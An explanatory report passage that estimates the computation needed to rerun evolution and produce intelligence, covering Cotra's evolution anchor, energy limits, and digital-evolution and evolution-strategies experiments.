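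For the amount of computation going on at any one time, she used nematodes, tiny worms that live almost everywhere. Estimates of their number run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per connection per second. The result, which she called the *evolution anchor*, is

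10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 10^25 FLOP/s, her estimate of the average rate at which brains on Earth have been computing. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, nearly reach that rate by themselves, with a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. But there were far fewer people for almost all of our history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so she used a worm to represent the average ancestor.

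The two estimates are closer than their ranges suggest. Cotra in effect counts 3 × 10^23 neurons, assuming 302 per worm, and about 33 FLOP/s for each neuron. Shulman and Bostrom count about 30 times as many neurons over a period about three times as long. If they had also used 33 FLOP/s per neuron, their total would be about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times hers. Most of the uncertainty is about how much of a neuron's detail a simulation has to include, which accounts for ten orders of magnitude in the table above. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that estimates for the human brain have a similar spread, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra calls her inputs rough guesses and says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other part of her forecast.

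### How large 10^41 FLOP is in 2026

The largest training run with a known size is that of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger. At her rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's animals would have done as much computation as Grok 4's training in 50 seconds. Developers rarely publish these figures, and the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some newer models have probably used more, but even a run a hundred times larger would equal less than two hours of evolution at that rate.

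All the world's AI chips together make a more generous comparison. Epoch AI measures them in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip with a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At the end of March 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20.2 million H100s, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). Together they could perform

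20.2 million × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^22 operations per second

At that speed, 10^41 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^18 seconds, or about 80 billion years, nearly six times the age of the universe. The real time would be longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the unit is based on specifications on paper, and that the count can include chips that have arrived but are not yet running. No company controls more than a fraction of the chips, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

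Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. After about 26 years of growth at that rate, all the chips in the world could in theory perform 10^41 FLOP in a year, but they would also need enough electricity to run.

### The energy bill

In January 2026 the world's AI chips, then equivalent to 15 million H100s, needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At peak speed, a joule powers at most about 3 × 10^12 operations, so 10^41 FLOP would take over 3 × 10^28 joules. *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (Winfield, 2014) puts humanity's energy use in 2010 at about 539 exajoules, or 5.4 × 10^20 joules. At that rate, the calculation would use all the world's energy for about 60 million years. Energy use has risen since 2010, but far too little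 to change the conclusion.

More efficient chips would help, but only up to a physical limit. Suppose an engineer could use as much energy every year for a century as the world used in 2010. To complete the calculation, the chips would need to perform about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, some 600,000 times as many as now. *Landauer's principle* sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at ordinary temperatures. If each FLOP erases between 100 and 1,000 bits, the most a chip can perform is between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, so the engineer would need chips that worked at about the physical limit. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid this limit, but today's AI chips don't work that way.

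The roboticist Alan Winfield made a much lower estimate of the energy needed to evolve an AI with human-level abilities. He estimated that simulating and testing one candidate with a neural network as complex as a human brain could take about 0.1 exajoules. He multiplied this by a million to account for population size, the number of generations, the other species that would have to evolve at the same time, and failed runs. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of world energy use at the 2010 rate.

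Winfield called the factor of a million very optimistic. A hundred candidates, a thousand generations, five species and two attempts already multiply to a million. His estimate of the energy needed per candidate, however, now looks far too high. Cotra puts the computation of a human brain from birth to the age of 32 at about 10^24 FLOP. Today's chips could perform that with about 3 × 10^11 joules, some 300,000 times less than Winfield allowed. At that rate, testing a million candidates for a lifetime each would use as much energy as the world consumed in about five hours of 2010. The total energy would then depend almost entirely on how many candidates the search needs, and a million is very few compared with the number of organisms in natural evolution.

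### A ceiling from sunlight

Another way to check the neuron counts is to ask how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate of this kind by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who treated the whole planet as a computer running on 4 × 10^24 joules a year. If all of that went into erasing bits as cheaply as Landauer's principle allows, at the 3-kelvin temperature of deep space, it would erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then made several deductions:

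- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin;
- two or three because each FLOP erases 100 to 1,000 bits;
- four or five because real systems work far from the limit;
- two or three because most of the energy played no part in evolution.

This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is ten thousand times Cotra's total.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the ceiling by assuming that all the energy turned into computation as efficiently as it does in a human brain. They report an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure, but it doesn't follow from the energy supply they describe. They call the 4 × 10^24 joules the balance between what the Earth receives from the Sun and what it radiates back. The real balance is close to zero, and 4 × 10^24 joules is roughly all the sunlight that the planet absorbs in a year. A brain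 that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so the bound should be

4 × 10^24 joules a year × 10^9 years × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

That is two million times Cotra's total, so it can't narrow her estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt released the work as a draft that might not be fully checked. Plants turn only about a thousandth of the absorbed sunlight into food, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^44 FLOP, and brains got only a small part of that food. The sunlight limit gives some reason to doubt that brains ever computed as much as the bottom two rows of the table for Shulman and Bostrom's estimate suggest, though those rows may still be right about the computation a detailed simulation would need. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself used.

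### What neuron counts leave out

Testing an animal's brain requires giving it things to sense and do. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that rerunning evolution would therefore require simulating the environment as well as the neurons, which might raise the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

Nobody knows how detailed the environment would have to be. At the coarse end, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere that needed about 4 × 10^16 FLOP for one day of weather. A billion years of weather at that level of detail would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, only 30 times as much as Grok 4's training. But weather models divide the air into cells kilometres wide, and they contain no food, shelter or rivals. At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meanderingmoose estimated the compute needed to simulate every atom. Multiplying ten billion people by 10^28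 atoms each, a factor of a million for other life and its surroundings, and one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP is much too little, since each atom interacts with others.

One reply to Sempere is to fix the amount of compute for simulating the environment and work out what it would allow. Giving the environment 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would add 40% to Cotra's rate, which is negligible in an estimate this rough. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s for a plot ten metres by ten. The figure for the plot is more than the peak speed of the hardware recommended for the video game *Minecraft*, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A designer could also simulate a smaller planet, or use less compute for places without animals.

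The same budget gives each of 10^21 worms only 4,000 FLOP/s of environment, less than half of what Cotra allows for its brain. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s, a fifth of a *Minecraft* machine's computing power, would raise the total from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. The person who worked out the budget doubts that the worms matter, and would give detailed surroundings only to larger animals. That may be right, but then there was little reason to count the worms' neurons, which account for all of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

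Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life, and made little progress. A smaller planet has fewer habitats and fewer animals, and so fewer mutations. Skipping the long periods in which little changed would save time, but choosing which to skip requires knowing which changes mattered. They also realised that they were starting to guess what evolution might have needed, when the anchor had appealed to them because it was based on what evolution did.

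Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's report that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that a rerun would also have to include the senses and limbs that connect a brain to its surroundings, because selection acts on what the animal does. Lin doesn't expect this to delay AI, given how good virtual reality already is, but thinks simulating the environment could take a significant share of the total computation.

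Lin's other objection concerns the space of brain designs that the computer would search. An evolutionary algorithm needs a code for brains in which random changes produce different brains, some of which work better. The code that evolution used can alter which cells connect to which, how signals feed back, how a cell's state changes from moment to moment, and how the wiring is rebuilt during life. Lin thinks this space of designs is much larger than the one covered by the algorithms of 2020, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Someone would have to define the space before running the search, however much computing power they had. They would also have to define it before they could set an upper limit on the computation needed by calculating how long it would take to try every design.

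Both neuron counts also leave out the roughly three billion years of life before there were any neurons. Shulman and Bostrom defend this by arguing that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Evolving that chemistry may have taken a large part of all selection so far, and including it would take a lot of computation. Between 4 and 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If simulating each one took just one FLOP/s, simulating that many for four billion years would take about 6 × 10^47 FLOP.

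However, Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that early evolution produced a valuable way of organising genomes, which gives mutation and selection a good representation to work with. Engineers who skip this period and begin with the first neurons may have to supply something as good themselves, and Lin objects that they don't know how. Cotra accepts that her estimate may leave out some necessary computation, including simulating the precursors of neurons and the DNA of very simple animals, which might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She also thought that engineers could easily improve on natural selection in some ways. She left the figure at 10^41 partly so that the two errors would offset each other.

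If evolution was lucky, a rerun also has to simulate planets where it failed. With one success per million planets, the expected compute for Cotra's version rises to 10^47 FLOP. Erdil thought luck should multiply the estimate by about a million at most. The argument used a model by Robin Hanson in which only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Erdil didn't multiply the compute by 10^20, because many separate searches are worth much less than one search that runs for the same total time. Erdil also gave a reason for adding nothing for luck. If all the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, and hard steps tend to come about 300 million years apart, the last hard step probably happened long before those abilities appeared. Both answers depend on Hanson's model. Unlike nature, an experimenter could save a copy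 of the simulation just before a difficult step and retry from there instead of starting again from the first neurons.

### What engineers could save

Accounting for each omission so far has raised the estimate of how much computation a rerun would need. But evolution mostly selected for things other than intelligence, and an engineer could leave much of that selection out.

Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste in natural evolution. Greater intelligence often lowers an animal's fitness, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In very dangerous places, animals die before they can benefit from being good learners. Much selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, where each side evolves just to keep up. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. An experimenter could score candidates on intelligence alone, arrange the tests from easy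 to hard so that each small improvement counted, and change the conditions if the population got stuck.

Cotra adds that food supply limits the size of natural populations, and that this limit is unrelated to how many animals an efficient search would need. She also points out that survival in the wild is a noisy test, because an animal with a slightly better brain may still starve or get eaten. A designed test could measure the ability the experimenter wants.

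Smaller populations could save a great deal if nothing else had to change. Suppose an experimenter simulated a single line of descent with a million animals alive at a time, whose brains averaged 10^10 FLOP/s, over the full 10^16 seconds. The total would be

10^6 × 10^10 × 10^16 = 10^32 FLOP

This is a billion times less than Cotra's figure, although the brains are a million times more powerful than a worm's. But real lineages evolved among predators, prey and parasites that were also evolving, and Winfield argues that artificial evolution would need whole ecosystems like this. A population of a million also produces far fewer mutations per generation than a larger one, so the experimenter might need more generations, which would offset some of the reduction.

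Shulman and Bostrom also think that an adequate test of an animal's intelligence might take far fewer operations than simulating every neuron throughout its life. AI programs already work in very abstract environments that take little computation to run, such as symbolic mathematics and simple games. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature, and suggest designing one that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem solving instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. A sceptic could insist that general intelligence will evolve only in a world much like our ancestors'. Shulman and Bostrom's view seems plausible, but nobody has evolved a general intelligence in either kind of world, so there is no direct evidence of how detailed the environment must be.

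Trained systems show that engineers sometimes need far less computation than evolution used. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At the average rate she estimates for evolution, that much computation would take a small fraction of a second. If engineers needed as much computation as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Partly for this reason, she gave only about a 10% probability that a transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than the evolution anchor predicts.

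AlphaStar, however, learned by gradient descent and started by imitating games that people had played. Language models likewise learn from text that people wrote. Their training data already contained some of what evolution had to discover, and they learned the rest using gradients, which selection can't calculate directly. Someone evolving a mind from very simple beginnings would have neither the human data nor the gradients, and so can't assume that the computation needed will fall by as much as it has with design plus training.

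Shulman and Bostrom don't claim to know the size of the savings. They write that these could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's total, the three figures give very different answers:

| Orders of magnitude saved | Computation left | Time needed at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^41 FLOP | 80 billion years on all the AI chips of March 2026 |
| 5 | 10^36 FLOP | 800,000 years on the same chips |
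| 10 | 10^31 FLOP | 8 years on the same chips |
| 25 | 10^16 FLOP | 5 seconds on one H100 |

If the shortcut in the last row were easy to find, someone would probably have found it by accident, because researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for far longer than that. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude is easier to believe from a higher starting estimate. From the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, it leaves about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4.

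### The price of a shortcut

An engineer taking a shortcut would do better to estimate how many candidates the search has to test and how much computation each test takes, rather than evolution's total computation. All the AI chips of March 2026, running at peak speed for a year, could perform about 1.3 × 10^30 operations. That would give about a million candidates the equivalent of a human brain's first 32 years, using Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP each. It could instead give about 10^15 candidates one second each at the speed of a human brain.

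Baum estimated, very roughly, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even at the low end, the year's budget would allow only about one operation per creature. A faithful rerun of evolution would need something like nature's number of animals and a world detailed enough to test them, so it is infeasible on any computer that people know how to build. Growth in the chip industry won't change that soon.

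Nobody can estimate the cost of a shortcut, because nobody knows how many candidates it would have to test or how much computation each would need. It might succeed with a million well-chosen candidates, or it might still need 10^25. A short test in a simple world would reduce the computation per candidate, but the test would also have to favour the earliest improvements that lead towards general intelligence over tricks that merely raise the score. Until someone knows how to write such a test, nobody can say whether a shortcut would cost less than an ordinary training run or far more than the world could afford.

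## Experiments that start evolution from random or simple programs

Researchers can't rerun evolution in full, but they have been evolving digital organisms on a small scale since the 1950s. The experiments differ in how much people built before selection began. Some start with a program that can already copy itself, and a few start with random bytes.

### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and ran it in a simulated computer called Tierra, whose memory holds 60,000 instructions (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The simulator occasionally flips a bit, so some copies differ from their parents. When the memory is about 80% full, the simulator starts deleting programs, and those that make errors get deleted sooner. Ray didn't score the programs, but those that copy themselves faster or last longer leave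 more copies.

Ray's ancestor marks its parts with short patterns of instructions and measures its own length by searching for the pattern at its end. One mutation can make the marker for its copying routine look like the end marker. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine. They can't reproduce alone, but they can run the copying routine of a nearby program, and they take less time to copy because they are shorter. These parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites evolved that could overcome it. *Hyper-parasites* appeared later. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite takes over the parasite's processor and uses it to copy itself.

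Ray programmed none of these relationships, but nothing in Tierra rewards intelligence. Memory and processor time are nearly uniform, so a program can do better mainly by exploiting its neighbours or copying itself with less work. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

Ray concluded that it is "rather easy to create life", but he had done difficult work first. He thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve because almost any mutation breaks a program, so he designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which programs find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using numerical addresses. He described his approach as "engineering over the early history of life".

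### Bodies that evolve to swim and walk

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 began as random descriptions, with no working ancestor, and relied on his software to copy them. The software turned each description into a body of jointed blocks, controlled by a network of sensors, simple functions and muscles. It tested each creature in a simulated physical world, kept the best fifth of a population of typically 300, and replaced the rest with mutated or recombined copies of the survivors. After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures paddled with flippers, some swam like snakes, and others crawled, hopped or shuffled on land.

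Sims chose the score, which for walkers was speed over the ground. A tall creature could have scored well by falling over, so he let each body collapse before its test began. He also had to program the simulated world. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Sims commented that the physics was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. The creatures' brains therefore used less than 5%. If evolving intelligence required the same ratio of physics to brain computation, an estimate of computing time based only on neurons would be too low by a factor of at least 20.

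### Avida and the value of partial success

Avida, a later system in Tierra's tradition, also evolves programs that copy themselves, but it runs them faster if they perform logical operations on numbers from their environment. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to test whether selection could produce an ability that requires many instructions to work together.

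Lenski and colleagues wrote an ancestor program of 50 instructions. Fifteen made it copy itself efficiently and the other 35 did nothing. The hardest task was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, *nand*, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five *nand* operations, and the shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions.

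Performing EQU multiplied an organism's speed by 32. Eight simpler functions multiplied it by between 2 and 16, depending on how many *nand* operations they needed. An organism that performed all nine therefore ran 2^25, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
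|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genotypes, about 21.5 million each on average, against 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve partial progress toward EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

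The mutations leading to EQU didn't always raise fitness. In that same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had made the next one valuable. Lucky sequences like this make it harder to predict from the rewards alone what a population can evolve.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that rewarding the simpler functions had rigged the experiment. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer would still have to supply the stages. The list of stages needn't be perfect, since no particular simpler function was essential to evolving EQU. But the experimenters could work out every simpler function of the same kind as EQU, and nobody has a comparable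 list for general intelligence.

### Self-replicators from random bytes

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, did without an ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 2^17 (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and repeated three steps:

1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end, making a tape of 128 bytes.
2. Run the tape from its first byte. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head to the other, or mark the ends of a loop. The other values do nothing.
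3. Stop after a limited number of steps, split the tape in the middle, and return both halves to the soup.

Instructions and data share one tape, so a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. Suppose the first program contains a loop that copies one byte of itself into the second half of the tape, moves both heads along, and repeats. When the tape splits, both halves contain the loop. Each can then overwrite another partner, and the number of copies grows rapidly. Selection then begins, although nobody has defined a fitness function or given the programs a way to reproduce.

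Self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing, in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs, which suggests that they rarely came straight from the initial random bytes. They appeared about as often without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

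Whether self-replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest self-replicator the researchers managed to write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant of the language in which one needed only 25 bytes, but none appeared there either. Each additional byte that must have one exact value makes a self-replicator 256 times less likely to arise by chance.

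In July 2026 a team that included two of the same researchers revised the claim about how self-replicators arise. The 2024 experiments had detected them only after they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests single programs, so they could count how many programs a search goes through before the first self-replicator. They compared the soup with simply drawing new programs at random:

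| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| The soup's own interactions | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

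A program of 64 uniformly random bytes contains only two or three instructions on average, so most of these programs do almost nothing. If half the bytes are instructions, the average rises to 32. The value 64 helps because a self-replicator works most easily if its heads start exactly 64 bytes apart, the length of one program. With these two adjustments, blind sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup.

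The soup's interactions still did better than some kinds of random search. When Knierim and colleagues changed about one byte in a hundred at a time, with all values equally likely, the search took 440 million programs. Interaction is also necessary for a self-replicator to spread once it exists. But the soup was much worse at finding the first self-replicator than a search with a little design by people who understood the language. They could make those adjustments because they knew what a self-replicator has to do. An experimenter trying to evolve intelligence would not know which mixture of parts to start with.

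### Programs that copy themselves and calculate

A program that only copies itself is no closer to intelligence than Ray's ancestor program. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tried to evolve copying and problem solving together from random bytes in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor, and ran them for a million epochs.

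The programs are divided among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. Before a program interacts with a partner, the system runs it on three values of *n* between 0 and 15 and checks its answers. If all three are right, the interaction goes ahead with a probability of 0.7 to 1, depending on how quickly the program finished. Otherwise, the probability is 0.3. Right answers therefore give a program more chances to run alongside a partner, but its own code still has to do the copying.

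The first self-replicators to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, so the number of solved tasks fell as they took over. Later ones used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A self-replicator built on LDIR can work with as few as four bytes, leaving 28 for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose as these programs replaced the earlier kind. That improvement came partly from the Z80's human designers, who supplied LDIR. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and the most similar instructions, programs evolved their own copying loop, but it took over much more slowly.

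These results are evidence against Ray's earlier doubt that the code of real machines could support much evolution. However, the emulator removed one kind of brittleness by wrapping every memory address round to somewhere on the tape, so a mutated address can't cause a crash.

Solving the harder polynomials depended on contact between niches. In the standard runs, 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population instead of from neighbouring cells. Without this migration, the niches solved only linear polynomials. When half of all pairings crossed niches, performance on the harder tasks also fell. Cicala and colleagues also gave the whole population one task at a time, so 32 times as many programs worked on each task. These populations never solved any tasks beyond the 15 simplest, even when nearly right answers received partial credit.

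Giving partial credit for a close number seems to have been the wrong way to guide evolution. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so computing *n*² takes a loop that adds *n* repeatedly. Code that outputs a close number may be unrelated to such a loop. A program from another niche may already contain useful code, and after it migrates, a small change could make it solve a harder task.

Cicala and colleagues tried supplying the stepping stones by hand. An obvious sequence, starting with *n*, *n*² and *n*³, worked poorly. A sequence starting with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n* did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks, but they identified it only after evolution had found it, by looking at the routes that successful lineages had commonly taken between niches.

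Building in the copying also helped. In a control experiment, the system copied programs itself, which left all 32 bytes free for calculation. Programs then solved each cubic polynomial in 21% to 31% of runs, compared with 4% to 7% when they had to evolve their own copying. They solved quadratics in over 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50% to 60%. Programs that evolved their own copying reached each solution by a wider variety of routes, but Cicala and colleagues found no advantage in this variety for solving the tasks.

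The most elaborate program came from an extended run with 64 niches. It computes *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* in 32 bytes, including the code to copy itself. It uses Horner's method, which nobody put into the system, nesting the multiplications as *n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*⁴)) so that it never has to store the separate powers of *n*.

### Why complexity levels off

*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, 2019) notes that most scientists believe biological evolution is *open-ended*, meaning that it keeps producing new kinds of organism. Digital evolution usually slows down. In Tierra's longest runs, most programs stayed close to 80 instructions long until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. Their length then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800 instructions and generally remained in that range. Two populations whose programs grew longer died out, probably because longer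 programs suffered too many copying errors. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002) observes that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity at first, "yet ultimately peter out".

Lewontin's three principles of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction guarantee change, but they don't guarantee that the change will go on being interesting. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) makes this point and proposes five requirements:

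- individuals that reproduce robustly;
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions;
- the ability to produce offspring more complex than the parent;
- mutations that lead to other viable individuals;
- a continuing drive to evolve.

Some of the plateaus fit this list. An Avida organism that performs all nine functions has no more tasks to gain from, so the pressure to evolve further weakens. The polynomial solvers have a fixed list of tasks and can't grow beyond 32 bytes. In Tierra, other programs provide a changing environment, which kept evolution going for longer, but programs there can do little except copy themselves and exploit other copiers.

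Adding the missing ingredients has proved difficult. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) suggests that this continuing difficulty reflects profound gaps in our understanding of how nature produced its organisms. Nature may also be an unfair standard. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* points out that an observation selection effect applies to the Earth's biosphere, which had to produce observers for us to be here studying it, but not to a computer model. Most biospheres may never get past bacteria, and if so, it is normal for digital evolution to stall.

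POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the shortage of new tasks by evolving the tasks too. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on easy ground. The system mutates the course to add gaps, stumps and rough terrain, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. An evolution strategy trains a separate neural network to control the walker on each course. The system periodically tries each controller on the other courses and copies it wherever it beats the current one.

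In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on one knee. A copy moved to a course with stumps and had to stand up to get over them. When its descendant returned to flat ground, it walked upright and soon outperformed the shuffler. Training directly on the hardest courses failed, and so did training on a series of courses that steadily approached them. Migration between polynomial niches seems to work for a similar reason, since a skill useful in one niche can solve a problem in another that direct selection could not.

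The original POET also eventually produced few new challenges, because its courses combined only a few kinds of obstacle. A 2020 version generated terrain with small evolving networks and continued to produce and solve new courses after the original had slowed down. But the task was always to move the same body across terrain. In 2024, OMNI-EPIC used a language model to write new tasks as code and judge which were interesting. This greatly widened the range of tasks, but the process was no longer evolution from scratch, because the model judging the tasks had been trained on human writing.

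### From polynomials to general intelligence

All these experiments relied on things that people had designed:

| Experiment | What people supplied | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A working self-replicator, an evolvable language, rules for memory and deletion | Shorter programs, parasites, defences |
| Sims's creatures | Copying, physics, body parts, functions for the brain, a score | Bodies and ways of moving |
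| Avida | A working self-replicator, a language, nine rewarded functions | Programs that perform the functions |
| Computational Life | A language with a copy instruction, the join-run-split procedure | Self-replication |
| Cicala and colleagues' soup | The same procedure, Z80 code, polynomials, niches, migration | Self-replication and arithmetic |
| POET | A walker's body, kinds of obstacle, limits on difficulty, a training method | Courses and controllers that can cross them |

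The experiments that began with random bytes show that designers don't have to supply a working self-replicator. Knierim and colleagues' sampling and the control with built-in copying show that a little design can greatly reduce the search needed.

The abilities that evolved are very far from general intelligence. Each polynomial task has only 16 possible inputs, and every answer fits in one byte, so a complete list of a task's answers would take 16 bytes. The programs never have to work out what the task is, and one that computes *n*³ can't learn a different polynomial from a few examples. A general intelligence would have to handle problems nobody had listed in advance.

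These experiments also used very little computation. Based on the settings that Cicala and colleagues give, one of their standard runs executes at most about 3 × 10^14 instructions, which is less than 10^-26 of Cotra's estimate for evolution even if each instruction counts as a FLOP. Their failure to produce intelligence is therefore weak evidence that evolution on a computer can't do so. But more computation won't necessarily restart progress in a stalled population. On the polynomials, having 32 times as many programs work on each task helped much less than letting one pairing in twenty cross between niches.

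## Experiments that pit evolutionary search against gradient training

Researchers can compare evolutionary search with gradient training by using both to train the same kind of network on the same task. Most of these tests use evolution strategies (ES), which estimate the gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed networks. In theory, ES should be at a heavy disadvantage in large networks. Experiments have found this disadvantage in some kinds of training, but in others ES has matched or beaten gradient methods.

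### Games and simulated robots

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans and colleagues (2017) used evolution strategies (ES) to train networks from random weights to play Atari video games and control simulated walking robots. They compared ES with *reinforcement learning*, which lets a network try actions and then uses backpropagation to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. ES needed three to ten times as much play to match a standard reinforcement learning method on most of the Atari games, but it took about an hour on 720 processor cores, while the other method took about a day. On 1,440 cores, ES taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes.

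Evolution strategies save time because they are easy to spread over many machines. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so the machines only need to exchange scores. Machines that split up backpropagation have to exchange gradients, which contain a number for every weight.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al., 2018) used a simpler genetic algorithm, which copied the best networks with random mutations, without estimating a gradient. It took about four hours on one desktop computer to evolve networks with about four million weights that rivalled reinforcement learning on several Atari games.

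Games suit evolutionary search because reinforcement learning also gets little information from them. The final score doesn't show which of thousands of actions produced it, and backpropagation can't trace the score back through the game. It can compute how to make an action more likely, but the network still has to find by trial which actions help.

### Tuning language models

Before 2025, ES experiments had mostly stopped at a few million weights, and many researchers assumed that billions were out of reach. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to tune every weight in seven language models, each with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and already trained on language by gradient descent. They tested only 30 perturbed copies of a model in each round. The main task was Countdown, a number puzzle in which the model might, for example, have to make 950 from 100, 50,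 6 and 3. One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

They compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. With the same number of training evaluations, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. In most cases, ES reached the same accuracy as reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the evaluations, whereas Salimans and colleagues had found that ES needed more evaluations than reinforcement learning on games.

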